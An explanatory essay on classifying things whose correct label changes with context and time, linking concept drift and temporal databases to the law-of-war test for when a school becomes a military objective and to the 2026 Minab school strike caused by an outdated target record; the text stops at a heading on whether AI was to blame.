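# Classifying things whose correct label changes with context and time

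## What it means for a correct label to change

Many labels are permanent, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat, but others depend on facts that change. A school is a civilian object under the law of war, and armies may not attack it. If soldiers move in and run operations from its classrooms, it can become a military objective, under a legal test that depends on the building's use and the circumstances. Once they leave, it is a civilian object again. The school may look the same in aerial photographs taken before, during and after the soldiers' stay.

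The Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack (GCPEA) counted more than 1,910 reports of military use of schools and universities in at least 25 countries in 2024 and 2025, in *Restrict Military Use of Education Institutions*. Some troops use a building as a firing position or for a night's shelter, while others set up weapons stores or operating bases and stay indefinitely.

A thing's status is the category it belongs to under some rule at a given moment. Machine-learning systems assign many kinds of status, such as whether a payment is suspicious or whether a post breaks a platform's rules. What such a system has learned can go out of date even while its inputs look the same as before.

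### What the label depends on

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a thing, the input, and returns a category, the label. Engineers usually train a classifier rather than write its rules by hand. They collect training data, which are past inputs paired with their correct labels, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its labels match the correct ones as closely as possible. Engineers then use the program to label new inputs, assuming that these relate to their correct labels in the same way the past inputs did.

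For the school, a photograph cannot settle the label. The correct label y depends on three things:

y = f(x, s, r)

Here x is what the model receives (the photograph), s is the current state of the entity (who is using the building, and for what), and r is the rule in force. The function f is the procedure that a person who had all three would follow to find the label, which is to apply the rule to the entity in its current state. A classifier that works only from photographs has to guess s and r.

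*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) sets up the problem in much the same way. An organisation holds complete information z about each case, and the correct label at time t is Q_t(z), where Q_t is the definition then in force. The deployed model receives only x = π(z), a cut-down version of z, because working out the true label may take slow database queries, long histories, outside services or a manual check, which are too slow for a model that must answer at once. In the notation above, s is among the things that π leaves out, and r is Q_t.

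Researchers have long called the missing information the hidden context, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines as information that is relevant to the label but absent from the input. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, give the example of "mild weather", which means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. Their more technical example is a system that learned to move work from overloaded computers in a cluster to idle ones. Whether a computer counted as overloaded depended on its work's mix of disk, processor and memory demands. The system received only the queue lengths as input, so the correct answer for the same queue lengths could change when the mix changed.

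A learner that receives only x can at best learn P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. That probability is an average over states the learner never observes. With the rule held at r,

P(y|x) = Σₛ P(s|x) · [f(x, s, r) = y]

where the square bracket counts as 1 if the equation inside it holds and as 0 if it does not. In words: add up the probabilities of all the states that would make y the right label. If soldiers occupy more of the buildings that share a certain look, P(s|x) moves and P(y|x) moves with it, while f stays exactly as it was. A new rule has a similar effect, because it alters which states count towards which label.

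Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, analyse a related case using structural causal models, which express each variable as a function of its direct causes plus noise. In their medical example, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If nobody records severity and the mix of patients shifts towards the severe, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes. They prove that the treatment's effect at any given severity stays the same, but point out that a learner without access to severity cannot establish this from the observed data alone. Similarly, in the school example, nobody can tell from pairs of photographs and labels alone whether the world or the labelling procedure changed.

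Keeping f fixed is partly a convention. We could equally describe each new rule as a new f, and Barboza and colleagues classify changes in the mechanism that produces the label as target drift. Listing r separately is more useful when the rule is a document that someone can look up and give to the system.

### Status change, rule change and correction

A parked car can illustrate the difference between a status change, a rule change and a correction. Suppose a driver pays for two hours, and the traffic warden's app lists the car as legally parked. When the two hours run out, the car is illegally parked. This is a status change, in which the facts about one entity change and the rule stays the same. It would be a rule change if the council turned the street into residents' parking while the driver still had an hour left, because the label would change although the car and the payment had not.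 Now suppose the warden mistypes the number plate, the app lists a paid-up car as illegal, and the council cancels the fine on appeal. This is a correction, because the first label was wrong from the start and neither the car nor the rule changed.

A status change, a correction and a rule change can look alike in a database, because each replaces one value with another, but the old value should be treated differently in each case. After a status change, the old label is still true for the earlier period, and it remains a good training example as long as it stays attached to the old state. After a correction, the old label is known never to have been true, and any model trained on it learned a mistake. After a rule change, the old label is still an accurate record of how the item was classified under the old rule, but it may be wrong as a training example for the new one.

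When a rule changes, existing labels may be wrong, but a new rule rarely changes all of them, and the length of the amendment is a poor guide to how many it changes. In Lamaakal's example, a bank's policy first flags a transaction as suspicious if it exceeds 5,000 units or is foreign. The revised policy flags a transaction if it exceeds a lower threshold and involves a mismatched device, or if it involves a blocked merchant. A stored transaction's correct label can therefore change even though its data stays the same. If the revision only lowered the threshold from 5,000 to 3,000, only transactions between those amounts could need new labels.

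In logic, the distinction between status change and correction dates back at least to Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), which separated two operations that earlier theory had treated as one. Updating changes a knowledge base to reflect a change in the world, as when a firm raises Joe's salary by 5%. Revising incorporates new information about a world that has not changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that the standard postulates for rational revision must be drastically modified to fit updating.

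A single observation can call for both recording a change in the world and correcting an earlier belief. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) describes a warehouse system that has inferred from yesterday's forecast that it is snowing on Route 1 and that trucks will be late. A truck then arrives on time. Either it got through the snow quickly or there was never any snow. If the second explanation is more plausible, the system should also revise when it expects the other trucks. Similarly, if a report says a school is empty of soldiers, they may have left, or the earlier report that they were there may have been false. If it was false, the source's other reports should be rechecked.

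### Drift: the same changes across many cases

Status changes happen to single entities. Statisticians usually look at whole streams of cases, and describe change through the joint probability of inputs and labels, which factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) uses this factorisation to distinguish kinds of shift. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a car detector trained on sunny days may be used in snow, but what counts as a car hasn't changed. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, more patients have influenza during an influenza season, but those who have it show the usual symptoms.

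Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), which means that identical inputs may correspond to different labels at different times (Holzinger and Colletti, *Drift Happens*, 2026). Usage varies, and Lee and colleagues add the condition that P(x) stays the same. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a widely used review, applies the term to any change in P(x, y) because a growing number of publications do so, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) does the same. To limit the confusion, *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses the name "pure covariate drift" for cases in which P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The narrow sense of concept drift applies to the school, whose photograph stays the same while its label changes. Such drift does not change the inputs, so nobody can detect it from unlabelled photographs.

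Real data rarely fit one definition neatly. Lee and colleagues studied models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next exercise correctly on an online learning platform. The share of correct answers in their data fell every year, from 72.8% in 2019–20 to 66.0% in 2023–24. P(y) therefore changed, but this is label shift only if the exercise histories typical of right and wrong answers stayed the same.

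Drift also varies in timing. It is sudden when a new relation replaces the old one at a single point; *When to Retrain* (2026) gives the example of a fraud pattern that changes overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new relations coexist for a while and the new one applies to a growing share of cases, as when users' preferences shift over some weeks. Many authors distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single relation changes continuously through intermediate forms. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains that no distinct boundary then separates old from new. In recurring drift, an earlier relation returns, as when weekdays follow a weekend, so a learner that has discarded what it knew must learn it again. One school can change status in an hour, while the schools of a region drift gradually as troops take over one after another.

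Labels can change without any drift. If soldiers leave ten schools and occupy ten others that look the same, the correct label changes for twenty buildings, but P(y|x) stays the same and statistics about the whole population would not reveal the change.

### The time of a fact and the time of its record

A system that keeps a record of s has to deal with two kinds of time. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as the time when it is true in the reality the database models, and its transaction time as the time when it is current in the database and can be retrieved. The database system generates transaction times itself, and nobody can change past ones. Valid times usually have to come from a user, so somebody must find out when the fact was true.

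Suppose troops enter a school on 3 March and a report reaches the database on 10 March. During the week in between, the entry "in civilian use" is a stale record, one that was true when written but no longer is. If no report ever comes, the occupation is a silent change, because the system relying on the old fact receives no message, error or new version number to signal it. A later inquiry into a decision made on 7 March would need to establish both whether troops were in the school that day (they were) and how the database listed the school that day (as civilian). *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a store of facts for language models that, for this reason, keeps both valid time, used to recover what was true on a past date, and transaction time, used to recover the answer the system would have given then.

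Keeping both times also makes it possible to tell a status change from a correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about the memory of AI agents, which are models that take actions through tools, often over many steps or sessions. An agent that stores both times can distinguish a fact that was later superseded from one that was always false. If the troops came on 3 March, the "civilian use" entry was valid until that date. If they had been there all along, the entry was never valid, even though the database held it for a time.

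Some systems use a single date for both when a change happened and when it was reported. In *LEDGER*, Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) built and tested a memory layer for coding agents that dates each value from the message that states it. They acknowledge that a message such as "we migrated last Tuesday" therefore puts the migration on the day of the message. Once the message has arrived, questions about the present are still answered correctly. In the school example, however, this method would permanently give the wrong answer about 7 March, and training data built from the record would pair a week of photographs with the wrong label.

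### A thousand buildings

Suppose troops use 10 of 1,000 buildings that look like schools from the air and, for simplicity, that military use settles the legal question. The photographs do not show which 10, so a model that works from images alone has to give all 1,000 the same answer. The best answer is "civilian", which is wrong for 10 buildings, or 1%, while "military" would be wrong for 990.

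Some months later, troops use 200 of the buildings. Labeling every building "civilian" is now wrong 200 times, and labeling every building "military" is wrong 800 times. "Civilian" is still the best image-only answer, but its error has risen to 20%. P(military|x) rose from 0.01 to 0.20 while f stayed the same. Because every input in the group looks alike, the change meets the definitions of both concept drift and label shift, which supports the remark by Cerqueira and colleagues that such categories are not mutually exclusive.

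Retraining on new, perfectly labelled photographs would usefully update the model's risk estimate to 20%, but its best single answer would stay the same. That answer would change only if troops used more than half of the buildings. If they used 600 of the 1,000, the best image-only answer would be "military" for every building, which would mislabel the 400 schools in civilian use.

A second model that also receives a reliable report of who occupies each building has s as well as x, and with the rule unchanged it makes no error in either period. But if the reports date from the first period and nobody has updated them, the model makes errors in the second. If the original 10 buildings are still among the 200 occupied, it misses the other 190, an error of 19%, hardly better than with the photographs alone. If troops have left those 10 and occupied 200 others, it mislabels 210 buildings, an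 error of 21%. This is worse than it would have done without the reports, and 10 of its errors are schools in civilian use that it labels as military.

Relying on such a label therefore requires several parts to work, and each can fail on its own. The system needs the rule now in force and a record of facts that somebody keeps current. The learner has to be trained on labels that were correct for their time, then combine the rule and record with the input. Something has to detect unannounced changes in the answer. Even a well-kept record can go stale between its last update and its use, so somebody or something has to check the facts again before acting on them.

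## How the law of war decides whether a school may be attacked

The rule for whether a school is a civilian object comes mainly from a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilian objects from military objectives at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives, so a school is a civilian object unless it counts as a military objective.

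Earlier lawyers tried to answer that with lists. In 1923 a commission of jurists at The Hague proposed one that included military works, arms factories and transport lines in military use. In 1956 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian guardian of the Geneva Conventions, proposed another. Neither became binding, and the Protocol contains a test instead. Sassòli and Cameron (2006), in *The Protection of Civilian Objects*, favour a test because it adapts to the actual situation and keeps people from assuming that some things are always open to attack and others never are. They note that Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war, has argued for a list, even if it is only illustrative. The Protocol's test requires somebody to know what is going on inside a building, whereas a list could classify it by type alone.

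### The two-part test

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. First, it must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its "nature, location, purpose or use". Second, destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in whole or in part, must offer the attacker "a definite military advantage" in "the circumstances ruling at the time".

Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* observes that an object that meets the first condition usually meets the second. The article considers the first condition easy to meet, citing the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol for the view that the object need only be "useful" to the armed forces. The commentary is stricter about the second condition and rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages".

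An object can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Sassòli and Cameron consider a situation in which an attacker would gain nothing by destroying a particular tank. Read literally, Article 52 makes that tank a civilian object. They doubt that it is one, but conclude that attacking it would be unlawful either way.

They also call the phrase about ruling circumstances crucial. Enemy troops could one day occupy almost any building, so without the phrase almost every building would already be a military objective. In the notation of the previous section, the phrase makes the current state s part of the rule r.

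States disagree about how broadly to assess the military advantage of an attack. Several declared when ratifying the Protocol that they would consider the attack as a whole rather than isolated parts. The United States goes further in its military manuals and assesses the advantage in the full context of war strategy. Under that approach, destroying a bridge that carries no military traffic that day can provide a military advantage as part of an effort against all the bridges in the area. Sassòli and Cameron accept that an attack can have many parts, but insist that it must be a finite event, not the entire war.

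### Nature, location, use and purpose

An object can meet the first condition on any of four grounds. The *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019) collects the examples that American manuals give for each.

Nature refers to the type of object. Military transport vehicles and command centres qualify by nature, but an ordinary school does not. Location refers to where the object stands. A mountain pass can qualify by location, and so can a house that gives enemy forces cover or a vantage point during fighting in a town. A school overlooking a contested river crossing might therefore qualify too.

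A building's "use" means its present function. Under the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, lodging combatants in a civilian building makes it a military objective. The ICRC's commentary treats a school that houses troops or headquarters staff the same way.

Purpose is the least intuitive ground, because in the Protocol it means intended future use, while in ordinary speech a school's purpose is teaching. Present function already falls under "use", so "purpose" would be redundant if it did not refer to the future. This ground allows an army to act before the enemy benefits from an object. The American example is a civilian airport whose runways the enemy may need immediately because its own military runways are out of action.

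### One school, five situations

Suppose a school goes through the following changes during a war.

| Situation | Status | Fact that decides it | Could a camera show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils are in class | Civilian object | The building has no military role | In part: pupils are visible outside, but a command post indoors might not be |
| The school closes and stands empty | Civilian object | The building still has no military role | In part: an empty yard is visible, but empty rooms are not |
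| The attacker captures an enemy plan to put a battalion there next week | Disputed | What the enemy intends, and how firmly | No |
| The battalion moves in and runs operations from the classrooms | Military objective, if attacking it offers a definite advantage | Present use | Sometimes: vehicles and aerials may be visible, but troops who stay indoors are not |
| The battalion leaves for good | Civilian object | The use has ended and nobody intends to resume it | In part: a camera may record the departure, but not whether the troops plan to return |

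Whether children are present does not decide the school's status in any of the five situations, although it is what a camera shows best. Closing the school removes the pupils, but the school remains a civilian object.

The battalion's arrival changes the school's status whether or not the troops acted properly in moving in. Under the American manual, a party may use a civilian object for military purposes, and that use makes it a military objective. However, Article 58 of the Protocol requires each side, as far as feasible, to move civilians under its control away from military objectives.

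Under American targeting doctrine, which Richard quotes, if enemy forces abandon a school they had occupied, the change "may preclude" treating it as a military objective. The word "may" allows for troops who intend to return. Sassòli and Cameron describe membership of the two categories, civilian object and military objective, as "neither fixed nor irreversible". The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law likewise states that civilian objects are protected unless, and for such time as, they are military objectives.

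### How certain an intended use must be

Lawyers could disagree about the captured plan even if they agreed on every fact. In the American manuals, "purpose" covers intended or possible future use. Almost any building could house soldiers, so if possible use were enough, "purpose" would cover nearly every school in a war zone. Sassòli and Cameron say this would make the distinction meaningless.

A captured plan is much better evidence than a possibility, because it records a decision about a specific building. It may still be a forgery, or the enemy may have abandoned the plan on learning of its capture. The attack must also meet the second condition, and the American manuals themselves require an advantage that is concrete and perceptible, not "merely hypothetical or speculative". If the battalion could just as easily move into the hotel next door, destroying an empty school would gain the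 attacker little.

Article 52(2) does not state how probable the future use must be, so two well-informed lawyers could carry out f, the labelling procedure, and reach different labels for the same school. A training set would then contain one reading of the law or the other, depending on who labelled it. The previous section left out this difficulty by treating f as something a well-informed person could simply carry out.

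### Objects that serve both soldiers and civilians

A power station may supply both homes and an army base. *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*, published by Articles of War, explains that the law has no intermediate category for such objects, which are often called dual-use. A station that meets the two-part test is a military objective. According to Just Security, this holds even if most of its output goes to civilians. By the same reasoning, a school with a headquarters in one wing and lessons in the other would be a military objective. The children would remain civilians, and the attacker would have to count the expected harm to them.

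The main dispute is over how indirect a contribution can be. Under the American manual, a contribution need not be direct, and supporting the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability is enough. Sassòli and Cameron argue that the drafters chose the words "effective" and "definite" to exclude indirect contributions and merely possible advantages.

The war with Iran revived this argument in 2026. *Two distinct reasons striking Iran's power plants is lawful* (2026) uses the American manual to argue that a power station can qualify. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026) extends the case to plants that power "war supporting" businesses controlled by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It adds that academic criticism of such attacks has faded since Ukraine made Russian oil facilities a central target. The Ukrainian example supports the war-sustaining view less than it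 appears to, because oil also fuels tanks and aircraft. Someone who rejects that view could therefore still accept many of those strikes. Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, restates the ordinary position that infrastructure must meet both parts of the test.

### A military objective may still be unlawful to attack

Even if the school is a military objective, an attack on it must also comply with Article 57 to be lawful. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not launch the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If several targets would offer a similar advantage, they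 must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

Proportionality sets no fixed ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. Suppose the battalion occupies one wing of the school and lessons continue in the other. An air strike might kill two hundred pupils at ten in the morning and none at two in the morning. The school is a military objective at both times, but the daytime attack could well be unlawful and the night attack lawful. A system that outputs only "military objective" therefore omits whether pupils are present, which may decide whether the attack is lawful and which a camera could show in this case.

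The duty to check continues after the decision to attack. An attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In doubtful cases, a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare requires reasonable grounds to believe that the object "has become and remains a military objective" (quoted in Nasu and Watts, 2023, *2023 DoD Manual Revision*). A month-old report of soldiers in a school can support the belief that the school became a military objective, but whether it supports the belief that the school remains one depends on how long troops tend to stay and on what anyone has observed since.

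### When nobody is sure

Article 52(3) mentions schools by name. If there is doubt about whether a school, a house, a place of worship or another object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Nasu and Watts point out that the presumption covers only doubt about use, not about location or purpose. It would therefore protect a school that may have soldiers inside, but would not resolve doubts about the captured plan. States differ over how much doubt is needed for it to apply. The United Kingdom requires "substantial doubt", while Norway's military manual weighs the doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking. The Protocol gives no probability at which doubt begins, so anyone turning the presumption into a decision rule for a machine has to choose one.

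The United States long rejected the presumption. In the 1980s its Joint Chiefs of Staff called it unworkable, arguing that it would cover railways and power plants and that commanders' decisions almost always involve some doubt. The first edition of the *Law of War Manual*, in 2015, said that customary law contained no such presumption and warned that one could encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilian objects. But it prohibited attacks based on speculation alone about a target's status.

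The department reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's General Counsel, described this as a legal duty in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). The revision also added a section on feasible ways to verify a target.

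Nasu and Watts criticise the new wording as broader than the Protocol's, because it applies from the outset and not only in cases of doubt. They also think "presumption" is the wrong word, since a footnote in the manual explains that combat does not follow the complex rules of evidence used in legal proceedings. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, considers the changes significant but says they create confusion about how to implement them. The Department of Defense said that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments of the information they had.

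The 2015 and 2023 texts both rest on the commander's good-faith judgment, so they may often lead to the same decision. They differ most clearly when there is no useful information about a building. The 2015 text prohibited attacks based on speculation but gave the building no default status, while the 2023 text makes "protected" the default.

### Hospitals and civilians who fight

Hospitals have additional protection. The ICRC (2017) lists them, along with blood transfusion centres and medical stores, among the medical units that the law specifically protects. Under Article 13 of the Protocol, a civilian hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function. Treating wounded soldiers is not such an act. Even after misuse, protection ends only once the other side has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where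 appropriate, and the warning has been ignored. Article 65 sets the same condition for civil defence organisations, such as rescue and firefighting services.

A school can become a military objective as soon as troops set up a headquarters in it, even if no one has sent a warning. Whoever labels a hospital also needs to know whether anyone sent a warning, when the warning's time limit expired and how the hospital responded. Imagery of the building cannot show the first two facts.

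People can also lose and regain protection. Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC published guidance on this phrase in 2009, which Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, summarise as a test with three requirements. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. It must have a direct causal link to the harm, and it must be designed to support one party to the conflict against another. A civilian who keeps lookout during an ambush meets the test, as does one who plants and detonates a bomb. A civilian who only assembles the bomb does not, because the harm is too indirect.

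Repeated participation is harder to classify. Suppose a farmer lays mines on Monday night and again on Thursday night, and works in his fields in between. Under the ICRC's guidance he regains protection after each operation, so nobody may target him on Wednesday. But under the same guidance, members of an organised armed group whose continuous function is to fight lose protection for as long as they hold that role. The American manual rejects this "revolving door" of lost and regained protection for civilians who show a pattern of taking part.

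Supporters of the ICRC's view worry that armies are poor at predicting who will fight again, and that a wrong guess kills a civilian. Supporters of the American view reply that the ICRC's rule lets a fighter attack when he chooses and be safe in between. In the notation used earlier, they disagree about what belongs in s. The ICRC mainly counts what the farmer is doing now, while the American view also counts what he has done before. A record of his past acts would therefore be essential on the American view but could mislead on the ICRC's.

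Saito and colleagues describe a newer difficulty, in which a civilian might configure an autonomous hacking system, give it a goal and let it select how to cause harm. They argue that the ICRC's causal test then fails to identify an act of direct participation, so there is no act to which "for such time as" can apply.

### Which states these rules bind

More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol, which applies to international armed conflicts. The United States signed it in 1977 but decided not to ratify it, and in 1987 President Reagan called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". Israel and Iran have not ratified it either. These states are still bound by customary international law, which arises from general practice that states accept as legally required.

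There is strong evidence that the two-part test is customary law. According to Dinstein's *Lawful targets of attack* (2016), the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held that Article 52(2) "is widely accepted as an expression of customary international law". Later treaties on particular weapons repeat the definition, and the United States has joined some of them. Richard records that Defense Department lawyers reviewing the Protocol considered the definition already customary. American manuals also treat proportionality and feasible precautions as binding, and the ICRC's study counts both as customary.

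Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether the presumption is customary law. The ICRC's study left it out of its formal rules, though the accompanying commentary leans in its favor. The basic rule on civilians who take part in hostilities is much less controversial than how long they lose protection. For hospitals, the duty to warn also appears in the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which every state has joined, so it does not depend on the Protocol.

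Sassòli and Cameron note that the treaty rules for civil wars contain no general protection of civilian objects. They argue that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters implies this protection anyway, since it would be absurd to treat an attack on a school as equivalent to one on a weapons factory.

Customary law matters most when neither side has ratified the Protocol. Neither the United States nor Iran had ratified it when the United States struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the attack was legal.

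## The Minab school strike and the record that was never updated

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike destroyed the school during the school day and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials have told reporters that the American target database still listed the site as a military facility, about ten years after it had become a school.

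### How a naval building became a school

In a reconstruction published about four months after the strike, the Associated Press reported that the building was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gives more precise dates. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. In 2022, new walls separated what is now a medical clinic from the buildings around it.

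The school still had some ties to the Guard. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions, although local children attended too. Under the two-part test, such ties do not make a school a military objective. Experts also said that being beside the compound, or even inside it, did not make the school a legitimate target. Officials familiar with the inquiry have blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, not on any military use of the school, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged in March that attackers were operating from schools in Iran.

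If the database entry dates from before the conversion, as these accounts imply, it became a stale record in about 2016.

### Where someone could have caught the change

An American analyst reportedly recorded in 2019 that the former naval building now looked like a school, but put the note in a digital tool with no link to the main target database. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a July 2026 letter in which 25 senators summarised the press reports of this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* traces the account to the Los Angeles Times. An unnamed US official gave AP a compatible account, saying that word of the discovery did not spread far enough between agencies and that the people developing targets never learned the building was a school. For anyone relying on the target database, this was still a silent change, because the note was stored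 elsewhere.

According to the senators' letter, analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database. One possible reason is that the naval base was still there, so a reviewer who checked only whether Minab had one would have correctly concluded that it did. The site may also have received little attention, since The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

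A separate list might have contradicted the entry. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and mosques. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024 as a branch chief, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. He said the centre was working on updates until Hegseth cut its staff.

Shortly before the war, commanders had another chance to catch the outdated record. Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said that databases carried warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that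 the alerts were built into the software for developing targets and called for the old intelligence to be reverified. Such an alert shows only that a record is old, so somebody still had to look at the site again to find out whether the record was wrong. The legal duty to verify a target also requires this check.

The last opportunity to catch the outdated record came just before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the usual procedure, as described by former military leaders. Planners choose fixed targets like the Minab base in advance, from a list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has compiled over decades. Reviewers look at each target again in the final 24 to 48 hours. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a computer comparison of satellite images from different dates. It is unclear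 whether anyone requested one for Minab.

The comparison could have revealed the new walls and entrances, but it began only if someone already suspected a problem. A reviewer with an entry that read "naval base" and a single current photograph had little reason to suspect one. Checking sources outside the military's own files would also have worked, since an internet search or a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

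Officers at Central Command then generated strike coordinates from the outdated data, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times and cited in TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*.

### The strike and the number of dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning. AP found that school staff decided to send the children home and phoned their parents, and that state media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. Some parents had already collected their children when the missiles arrived.

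*UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), from the advocacy outlet YAC News, summarises the account that a UN fact-finding mission on Iran published in September. The mission placed the attack between 10:30 and 11:30 and identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. It found that one munition struck the lower floor and another shortly afterwards struck the upper floor, where children had moved. AP could not verify how many munitions hit the school. The mission also concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact". If so, the missile hit the building that planners had chosen, and their mistake was in what they believed the building to be.

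Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The pupils included 73 boys, though many reports describe a girls' school. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and told AP it expected a final figure between 157 and 168.

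News organisations differ on whom the Iranian state media figure of 168 includes. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives it as the total number of victims, while Cohen gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and the senators' letter put the total at 175 or more. The prosecutor's and Airwars' figures have the best support, because the prosecutor itemised the victims and Airwars identified them individually.

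### An inquiry without a published report

Within days of the strike, Reuters reported on 5 March, an initial internal military investigation had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon then gave a fuller inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*). The senators demanded the findings by 20 July and did not get them.

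After a strike, analysts normally establish whether it hit its target and what damage it did. Analysts, usually at the DIA, then review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, nobody had ordered this second review for Minab. They called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the review. Central Command had also restricted access to what its own personnel told investigators, although commanders still striking Iran could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes.

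On 19 September the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV ran *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). The story relied on officials involved in the inquiry, although its headline could suggest that the Pentagon had published its findings. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from the same month that also relied on officials involved in the inquiry. Those officials described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

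In October, Crust News relayed another Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. No release is known as of the first days of December. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

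The evidence is uneven. Satellite images document the building's conversion, video and munitions analysis support the identification of the missile, and Airwars has named the dead. The account of what happened inside the American system, including the 2019 note, the later reviews and the bypassed warnings, depends mostly on officials who spoke anonymously, though Bryant gave his name when he discussed the no-strike list. The senators' letter repeats press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The anonymous accounts are consistent with each other, but some may come from the same people.

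The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and it considered the failure to update the database "beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. President Trump has at different times blamed Iran, said that mistakes happen in war, and accepted that old intelligence might have played a part.

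### Whether AI was to blame

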